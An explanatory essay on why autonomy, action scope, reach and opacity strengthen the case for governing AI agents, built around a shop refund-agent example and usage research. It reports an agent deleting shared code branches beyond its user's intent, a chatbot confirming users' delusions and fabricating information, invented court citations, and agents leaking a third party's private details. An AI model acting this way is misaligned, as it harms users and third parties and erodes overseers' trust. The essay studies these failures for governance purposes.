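# Why autonomy, scale and opacity raise the need to govern generative and agentic AI

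## Generative AI, AI agents and the argument for governing them

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces content, such as text, images or computer code, in response to a request. An AI agent uses the same kind of software to pursue a goal over several steps, with tools that can change things outside the conversation, such as by sending an email, editing a database or paying a bill. A growing number of lawyers, computer scientists and officials argue that the spread of agents makes AI governance more important because these systems act with less human checking, can change more things, run in more places and are harder to inspect. The argument has at least six separate premises, and someone could accept several of them and still reject the conclusion.

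### From a model to an agent

A generative system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training until it captures patterns in the training data. The product people use includes more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. A generative system produces content, which a person then uses or ignores.

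An online shop might rent a model to help its customer-service staff. When a customer writes that her blood-pressure monitor does not work, the model drafts a reply, which a clerk either corrects and sends or deletes. If the draft promises a refund that the shop does not owe, the promise does not reach the customer unless the clerk sends it.

The shop's engineers can turn this model into an agent without retraining it. They write a program around it, known as scaffolding, which runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal ("resolve this complaint") and a list of tools. If the model's output is a request to use a tool, for instance to look up the order, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a step limit.

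*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) divides what the scaffolding adds into planning, memory and tool use. Planning breaks a large task into smaller ones. Memory is an external store of notes and records that the agent can search. Tools mostly work through application programming interfaces, which let one program give commands to another. Permissions determine which commands succeed. For example, the shop's payment system might accept refunds of up to £50 from the agent's account and refuse anything larger.

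The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action, which are easy to confuse. In the shop, where the model now issues refunds, the output is a line of text proposing a £40 refund. The decision comes when the scaffolding accepts that line as the next step, and the action when £40 leaves the account. The shop can put a control between output and decision, by screening the text before the scaffolding accepts it, or between decision and action, by capping the payment whatever the text says.

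The shop has given up control over how the agent resolves a complaint. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which passes to the agent. The shop asks the agent to resolve the complaint, and the agent may do so by sending a replacement, paying a refund or asking for a photograph. Using a model as an agent can also change how it behaves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots.

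In the third stage, the agent hands work to other agents. The refund agent passes the return of the broken monitor to a second agent, which books couriers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats each hand-off as an event to govern separately. The receiving agent should get no more authority than the sending agent had, the relevant context should carry over, and the hand-off should be recorded.

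Limits on each agent may still not be enough. Suppose the customer mentions in the chat that her mother has gone into hospital. The refund agent has permission to read complaints, and passes the reason for the return to the courier agent. The courier agent has permission to write notes to drivers, and includes the reason in the collection request, next to the mother's address. The courier firm can now tell that the mother's flat is empty. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes how two agents can each stay within their permissions while their combined actions break a rule that neither broke alone. Checking each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

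No definition of "agent" commands general agreement. Singapore's official framework for agentic AI concedes as much in a passage that Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, quote, and it falls back on common features such as independent planning and action over several steps. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no test altogether. For them a system becomes more agentic as it scores higher on four characteristics:

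- underspecification, meaning that it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, meaning that its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness, meaning that it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, meaning that its decisions depend on one another over time.

The drafting tool scores low on directness because its drafts go through the clerk before reaching the customer. The refund agent scores high, even though it uses the same model.

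### Who is involved, and what governance covers

The developer builds the model. The deployer, in the example the shop, puts it to work. The user is whoever operates the system day to day. At first this is the clerk, and later it is the customer typing into the chat window. A third party is someone, such as the mother, who is affected by the system but did not agree to its use. The deployment context is the task, users, systems and permissions for which the shop set up the agent.

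Legal writing does not use these words consistently. The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for firms in the middle of the chain that adapt a model to a more specific purpose. Their "recipient", at the end of the chain, experiences the AI's action but has no part in producing it.

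Governance means the rules, institutions and practices, inside firms and in public law, that determine what AI systems may do, who monitors them and who is accountable for them. The term is so broad that two people who both want "more governance" may want different parts of it.

Some governance happens inside the shop, where managers set the £50 cap, log every tool call and have someone read a sample of conversations each week. Reed and colleagues found much the same cycle in all the regulatory regimes they studied, with firms required to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure and correct what failed. Developers also have internal rules. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such risk management as still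 largely voluntary.

Contracts and standards connect firms to one another. A developer's terms of service might forbid certain uses, and a payment company might require records. Governments also issue guidance. Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as advice to organisations on deploying agents responsibly. By May, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) had reached version 1.5.

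Liability applies after a loss, when a court decides who pays, though the prospect of paying may make firms more careful beforehand. Regulation sets duties in advance and empowers a public body to enforce them. The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight for some systems. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes as far as imposing what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for self-driving cars.

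### Where the argument comes from

The core of the argument is more than sixty years old. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but thought this would be little comfort if the understanding came long after the machine had finished its task. He described this as a problem of feedback, since people who cannot keep pace with a machine may not know until too late when to turn it off. For example, the owner of a bottle factory running a program for maximum productivity could go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener therefore warned that people who cannot step in once a machine is running should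 first be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" matches what they really want. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Chan and colleagues challenged a similar modern view, the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They focused on the harms of systems that pursue goals in the world with little instruction, rather than on familiar harms such as toxic text. Two years later, Kolt made the same distinction between content and action, calling generative systems "tools" and agents "actors".

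### The argument in six premises

1. More autonomy means that people check fewer actions before they take effect. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. The clerk read every draft, whereas nobody reads a £40 refund before the money goes. AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023, needed its user's consent for certain actions, and Kolt notes that its developers intended to relax that requirement over time.

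2. A wider action scope means that an unchecked action can do more. Action scope is the range of things a system is able to change, given its tools and permissions. A mistake in a draft is a bad sentence, and the same mistake with access to the payment system costs money. Kolt's illustration is phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords: a chatbot can explain how to run such a campaign, and an agent can run it.

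3. Wider reach repeats a fault in many places. Reach is the number of people, places and tasks that one system or model affects. A clerk who misreads the returns policy makes mistakes at one desk. A model that misreads it may do so in every conversation, and in other shops that rent the same model. Small decisions can add up in this way. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

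4. Effects pass to third parties. Propagation is the passing of an action's effects from the deployment context to people or systems outside it. The mother never used the shop's chat window and had no chance to refuse, yet the note to the courier concerned her home.

5. Opacity delays the discovery of faults and blurs who caused them. Opacity is the lack of what a given person would need to know in order to understand, predict or check a system. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge scatters along the supply chain. Developers know their models' failure modes but not how others will use the models, deployers customise them and often have less technical skill, and users know their own purposes but may never hear of weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found.

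6. Private incentives and existing law do not fully correct this. The shop saves the clerk's time and bears only part of the harm. Chan and colleagues expect firms to profit from more agentic systems, partly because such systems need less human labour. As for law, Reed and colleagues argue that regulators devised current approaches on the assumption that humans exercise control, and that autonomous AI can break the link between control and responsibility. Kolt doubts, on the basis of agency law and economics, that the usual ways of keeping human agents in line will work on artificial ones.

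The conclusion is that the need for governance grows as systems gain autonomy, action scope and reach and become more opaque.

The premises build on one another, as an invented example shows. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 refund requests a day and the model gets one in a hundred wrong. A clerk who catches nine in ten of those 20 errors lets two through. Without the clerk, all 20 go through. If 40 shops of the same size use the model in the same way, 800 errors go through each day, or 5,600 if nobody notices for a week. Raising the refund cap from £50 to £500 multiplies the largest possible loss on each refund by ten. The potential losses grow at each step even though the model's accuracy stays the same.

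Governance includes a firm's own controls, so the first five premises already give the shop a reason to manage its agent more carefully. If the shop had to pay for every wrong refund and for whatever followed from the note to the courier, it might rehire the clerk without anyone telling it to. According to premise 6, the shop's own interest and existing law together will not produce enough care. Without that premise, the argument gives outsiders little reason to step in.

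### What "more important" can mean

Governance becomes more important when the stakes rise, because more harm then depends on whether it works, even if it is working well. It also becomes more important when the gap widens between the governance a system needs and the governance it gets. These changes often happen together, but either can happen alone. If the shop raises its refund cap to £500 and adds a second approval for large sums, the stakes rise but the gap may not change. If it leaves the agent as it is and cuts the staff who read the weekly sample, the gap widens even though the agent can do nothing new.

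Kolt's phishing example illustrates the stakes. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) argues that existing frameworks leave a gap because they assume that human operators review a system's outputs, while agents take sequences of consequential actions on their own. The Singapore Consensus supports both points, describing agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common in an ecosystem that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices.

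Raji and Bashir cite figures from the accounting firm KPMG that put deployment of AI agents by organisations at about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. But they found only one formal framework written specifically for agentic AI, Singapore's. That count probably overstates the shortfall in governance because, as they also point out, general AI principles and data-privacy law already apply to agents.

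## Autonomy and action scope

The argument's first two premises concern how much an agent does without a person's approval and how much it can change when it acts. Researchers have proposed scales for both. Most evidence on whether the premises hold comes from coding agents, which write and run software for their users.

### Autonomy, automation, agency and capability

A welding robot in a car plant can run all night without anyone approving a weld, but an engineer specified every movement in advance. This is automation, in which a machine carries out steps that someone has already fixed. The robot meets only half the definition of autonomy, because it acts without approval but not without direction. The refund agent also runs without approval, but nobody fixed its steps, and the shop learns from the log how it resolved a complaint.

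Roboticists use "autonomy" more loosely, for any machine's ability to work a long time without an operator. Chan and colleagues call many factory robots highly autonomous in this sense but not agentic, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Of the four marks of agency in their account (underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning), autonomy is closest to directness of impact and overlaps somewhat with the rest. The welding robot's impact is very direct, since no person stands between it and the metal. Its task has almost no underspecification, because its instructions cover everything it does. An inspector could read those instructions before the shift and know what the robot would do, but could not do the same for the refund agent.

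Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, meaning how well it performs a task. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator might process huge numbers of sums in the background without supervision, which gives it high autonomy but low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has low autonomy but high agency. Agency in this sense depends heavily on tools, so it is closer to action scope than to what Chan and colleagues mean by agency.

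### Two scales of autonomy

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The "principal" is whoever the system works for, usually a person or group.

- A.0, no autonomy: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it performs one automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
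- A.2, partial: it performs a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged, ready to take control at any time.
- A.3, intermediate: it performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it when those circumstances do not hold.
- A.5, full: it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

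They place ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and a Waymo self-driving car at A.4.

Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Their example uses the same agent at every level, with the same model, tools and computer, to handle the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. With the user as operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
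2. With the user as collaborator, the two edit a shared plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of them.
3. With the user as consultant, the agent plans and does the work and asks for guidance, for example on which literature to read more deeply. The user can comment and ask for changes but cannot take the work over.
4. With the user as approver, the agent gets in touch only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on something consequential.
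5. With the user as observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale measures autonomy as a capacity, while Feng and colleagues' scale measures how far designers built the agent to act without its user. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, at A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But nobody helps it choose a move, so during a game its user would presumably count as an observer, the highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

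The top levels do not match either. Nobody oversees or controls an agent at A.5, whereas the observer at Feng and colleagues' highest level keeps a log and an off-switch, so an agent at that level might reach only A.4. Both teams are wary of their highest level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is robustly aligned, has very limited capabilities and cannot affect anything outside a contained setting. Feng and colleagues see a case for their highest level in sealed test environments, and perhaps where a user's interventions would make the result worse. Other researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

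The test Feng and colleagues propose partly undoes their separation of autonomy from capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent passes a chosen threshold, it is rated level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. An agent would get the same lower level whether it failed the first round because its designers told it to wait for a signature or because it was not good enough to finish alone.

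Both scales also allow another AI system to take the human's place. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so when the refund agent asks the courier agent for a collection, the refund agent is the user. The courier agent could consult it at every turn and get a low autonomy score without any person being involved. Even when the user is human, they may be the wrong person to approve the action. A customer who clicks "yes" to a £40 refund has approved it, but her approval doesn't check whether the shop owes her the money. For premise 1, approval counts only if it comes from a person with both the knowledge and the motive to refuse.

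### Action scope and the efficacy matrix

Action scope is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy, an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. Their efficacy score combines how much the agent can change and what kind of environment it operates in. Simulated environments have controlled boundaries, and people can often reset them. In mediated environments, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In physical environments, it acts on material things directly.

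| Environment | Agent only observes | Agent can change a little | Agent can change a lot | Agent has near-total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Each step down or to the right in the matrix adds one point, except in the column for agents that only observe. An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same score, E.3, as one with limited control of physical equipment, even though a reset might undo everything the first agent did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guidance and suggest that speed, scale or reversibility could be added.

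A larger difficulty is that the refund agent does not fit any of the three environments. Its payments are real but not physical, and it makes them without going through a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools raises the same problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it E.3 because it acts mainly through people but can also affect the world more directly by sending commands to other software. Much of what office agents do also fits none of the three environments.

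Even within one kind of environment, some actions are easier to undo than others. The clerk can delete a bad draft without losing anything. The shop might recover a mistaken £40 refund, with some effort and a loss of goodwill, but it cannot make a driver forget that a customer's mother is in hospital. Whether someone can undo an action often depends on things outside the agent, such as whether anyone kept a backup and how soon anyone noticed the mistake.

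If a manager decides all refunds above £50, the shop's scores on the two scales are roughly as follows. These scores are judgements, and other readers of the definitions could set some of them a level higher or lower.

| Stage | Autonomy | Role of the shop's staff | Efficacy | Can the shop undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts replies | A.1 | Operator | E.2 | Yes, before sending |
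| Agent pays refunds | A.3 or A.4 | Approver above £50, observer below | E.2 to E.3 | Sometimes |
| Agent also instructs courier agent | A.4 | Mostly observer | E.3 | Not once a driver has read the note |

The definitions do not make clear whether the refund agent is at A.3 or A.4. It is at A.3 if a large refund counts as a critical decision that needs the manager, but at A.4 if small refunds count as the circumstances in which it works alone. A rule that required more oversight at A.4 would therefore cover the agent only under the second reading.

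Every row uses the same model, so anyone who tested only the shop's model would miss the whole change from the first row to the third. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that a single model's profile may vary hugely with the tools and environment around it. Feng and colleagues take the same view, and propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A certificate would lapse whenever the developer changed the agent's tools or setting, for instance by adding a tool that can alter a database.

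### Does approval check anything?

Premise 1 is that people check fewer actions before they take effect when a system has more autonomy. As a claim about the number of checks, this is nearly true by definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that higher autonomy is possible only if outside direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. But the premise supports a case for governance only if the lost checks were catching problems.

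Feng and colleagues worry that people in the approver's role will stop paying attention and approve whatever appears. The largest test of this comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of these requests. Careful users could also approve that many, since most commands are harmless. If only one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for the work ahead. Some of those rejections were probably about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they still suggest that the same people engage more with one request about the whole job than with many requests about its parts.

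Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, so the right answer was to refuse. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, did. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

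Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to make human approval look ineffective. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The 13.6% catch rate is low enough that the conclusion would hold even with a fairly large error.

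The shop's clerk reviews drafts for 2,000 requests a day, with 20 errors among them. If she catches nine in ten errors, two get through. At the testers' average rate, about 17 would get through, and at their late-session rate, 19. Removing her review would therefore add 18 errors a day in the first case but only one in the last. The testers' rates don't transfer directly, because reading customer letters is different from reading computer commands. But a clerk who reads 2,000 drafts in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, and it would be surprising if she kept catching nine in ten errors.

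This narrows the gap between Feng and colleagues' top two levels of autonomy. They note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to take a risky action is about as dangerous as one that needs none. If the reviewer refuses just one dangerous command in twenty, requiring approval makes little difference in practice.

### How much autonomy people grant

People also choose to give up approval. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed millions of interactions with its models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

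Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, though Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction whoever is watching. Either way, more of the checking happens after the agent has started to act. That works for a program a user can test before releasing it, but less well for a payment. It also raises Wiener's worry that people may learn what a machine is doing only when it is too late to stop it.

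Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in a sample of these stops, only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

Among businesses that build their own products on Anthropic's models, some kind of human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. One innocent explanation for the pattern is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but people still check least where the agent has the most decisions to make.

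The data also support Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a choice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, but probably would have jumped at those releases if capability alone had been the cause. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

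Anthropic argues that governments should not require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells a product that such a rule would slow down, but its evidence on approval habits supports the argument. The evidence suggests focusing limited human attention on plans and irreversible actions, where people use it well, rather than removing oversight.

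### What a time horizon measures

Writers often cite the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as evidence that agents are becoming more autonomous. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

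In an update to its data, METR (2026) estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth then sped up. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

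In its January note, METR describes a model's horizon as the amount of human labour the model can replace at a 50% success rate. METR says people misinterpret the horizon when they read it as the time an agent can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The horizon also does not show how much autonomy people have granted a model. Anthropic notes that its model Claude Opus 4.5 has a METR horizon of nearly five hours, while even the top 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is human working time on test tasks and the second is elapsed time in real use, where people interrupt. Anthropic still takes its evidence as a whole to mean that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

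The exact time horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with allowance for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A ten-hour horizon might then really be a little over four hours, or as much as 23. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

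It is also unclear how well results on checkable tasks carry over to messier work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticises the extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but the gap is a good reason not to read a horizon as a forecast of what an agent will manage in an office.

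For premise 1, a time horizon is evidence about capability. As agents become able to finish longer tasks, people are more tempted to grant them autonomy by handing over whole tasks and looking only at the result. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound when no user steps in. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the job, its chance of finishing a job of *n* steps correctly is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about one half at 69 steps. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it shows why an agent that is reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a long task.

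### A wider scope makes the same mistake worse

Premise 2 is that an unchecked action can do more when an agent's action scope is wider. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour. Programmers keep separate lines of work on a project in "branches", some on their own machines and some on a server that colleagues share. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and deleted those that matched. The user may have meant only the local copies.

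The agent had the access it needed for the deletion, and nobody had broken into any system. Anthropic classes this and similar cases as overeagerness, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than its user intended. It does not report how much work was lost or whether anyone recovered it. A deleted branch would be easy to restore if a colleague still had a copy, but otherwise the work may be permanently lost.

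A chatbot could misread the same request in the same way, but it would only suggest a command, and the user could notice the word "remote" before running it. The permission to delete turned the mistake into a loss. A new employee with the same access might well have done the same, so premise 2 is not unique to AI. Employers usually limit what new staff can delete and watch them more closely at first.

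Action scope matters much less when autonomy is low, and vice versa. An agent that can only use a calculator, for example, can run unsupervised for years without hurting anyone. So far, people seem to have avoided combining high autonomy with broad action scope. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were tests rather than real use.

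Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test work before it matters. Anthropic expects high-risk, highly autonomous agents to become more common as other industries adopt agents.

### Would narrow permissions be enough?

Someone might accept both premises and still think the shop can solve the problem simply by giving the agent only the permissions its task needs and letting the payment system refuse everything else. On this view, autonomy hardly matters because the agent cannot do anything serious.

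A permission limit works whatever the model outputs and however cleverly a customer argues. Nobody has to understand the model or stay alert through 2,000 requests. The £50 cap applies only to each refund, so 2,000 wrong refunds in a day would cost up to £100,000, but the shop can add a daily limit. For an agent with one well-defined job, a few rules like these greatly weaken premise 2.

Permission limits do not stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. A coding assistant that could never delete a branch would be less useful, but no setting distinguishes an old branch nobody wants from one a colleague is about to return to. A £50 cap on refunds likewise allows every mistaken refund of £40.

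Permissions can also combine to allow actions that no single permission allows. The customer's hospital news reached a driver because one agent could read complaints and another could write notes. The same problem can arise with a single agent that has two routine permissions, one to edit files in a folder and one to run a project's tests. Tests are programs, so the agent could write and run a test that deletes a database, even though neither permission mentions databases. Whether the deletion succeeds depends on what else the computer allows. Checking for such combinations gets harder as permissions accumulate. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 30 make 435, not counting longer sequences or the order of the steps.

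Some permissions are broader from the start than they look. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every command, and another 43% had a rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python. Because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs, Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent.

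Narrow permissions interrupt work, and people who want the work done widen them, so these users were not necessarily being foolish. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. By June 2026, about half of users had a rule allowing some commands automatically, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. To keep permissions narrow, someone has to decide what each task needs, look for dangerous combinations, review the settings when the tools change and resist requests to loosen them. This work is governance inside the firm, so the objection is a proposal about what kind of governance to have.

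## Reach and correlated failure

Narrow permissions limit what the shop's agent can do, but they don't affect the other shops that rent the same model. Premise 3, that wider reach repeats a fault in many places, is hard to dispute as arithmetic. Whether the repetition calls for more governance depends partly on whether the faults occur separately or together.

### Users, copies and speed

The "scale" of AI can mean any of three separate quantities, namely how many people use one model, how many copies of an agent run at once, or how fast each copy works. The shop's 2,000 daily requests might need only ten copies of the refund agent, each handling 20 requests an hour over a ten-hour day. A research firm with one employee might run 10,000 copies of an agent overnight.

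The most popular models are very widely used. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 article on the Chinese news site DoNews that relayed a Bloomberg report. In February the company had reported 900 million. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same in a weekly total as someone who consults ChatGPT all day.

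The research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI agents the world's chips could run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that this capacity had grown much faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) projected that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Working day and night, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up.

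Their comparison counts only hours, and they add that agents can work much faster than people. Speed matters for governance because a faster agent takes more actions before anyone notices a problem. The expected number of faults is the number of copies multiplied by the tasks each copy does per hour, the fault rate, and the hours until someone stops the agent. With ten copies each handling 20 requests an hour and one error in a hundred requests, the shop makes two mistakes an hour, or 20 if nobody checks until the end of a ten-hour day. If the copies worked ten times as fast and had enough requests to fill their time, the shop would make 200 mistakes that day.

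Doubling the number of copies has the same effect on this total as doubling their speed, but the remedies differ. The shop can offset speed by holding every refund for an hour before paying it, and it can cap the number of copies. If the fault is in the model, neither step helps the other shops that use that model.

### When rare faults become common

Suppose a model makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks. Over a million tasks, it will make that mistake 100 times on average. A tester who tries 1,000 tasks before release has less than a 10% chance of seeing the mistake, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. A fault can therefore be rare enough for testing to miss and still happen many times a day in use.

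Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured a fault of this kind. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They rated the potential for distorting beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations (roughly 1 in 1,300), for example where Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them at the same rate.

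To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. Moderate cases, at about 1 in 245 conversations according to Anthropic's summary of the study, were about five times as common as severe ones, so mistaking a small share of them for severe would noticeably inflate the severe rate. The small model also wrongly removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the measured rates.

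The 1 in 1,300 figure also measures potential distortion rather than confirmed harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. The researchers consider this a lower bound because people may not return to the chat to describe what they did next. They saw each conversation in isolation, and only on one company's consumer service. The study also doesn't compare Claude's responses with what the same users would have heard from a friend or an online forum. It gives a good idea of how many worrying conversations occur, but it can't show how much worse off they leave users.

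The rate varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. A company that judged its chatbot by the overall rate could miss a serious problem in a relationship-advice product built on the same model.

### Invented citations in court

Models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and references, and lawyers have included them in court filings. This is a fault in a generative system rather than an agent, since a person reads the text and decides to file it. The opposing side may then pay someone to look for a case that does not exist, and the judge loses time as well.

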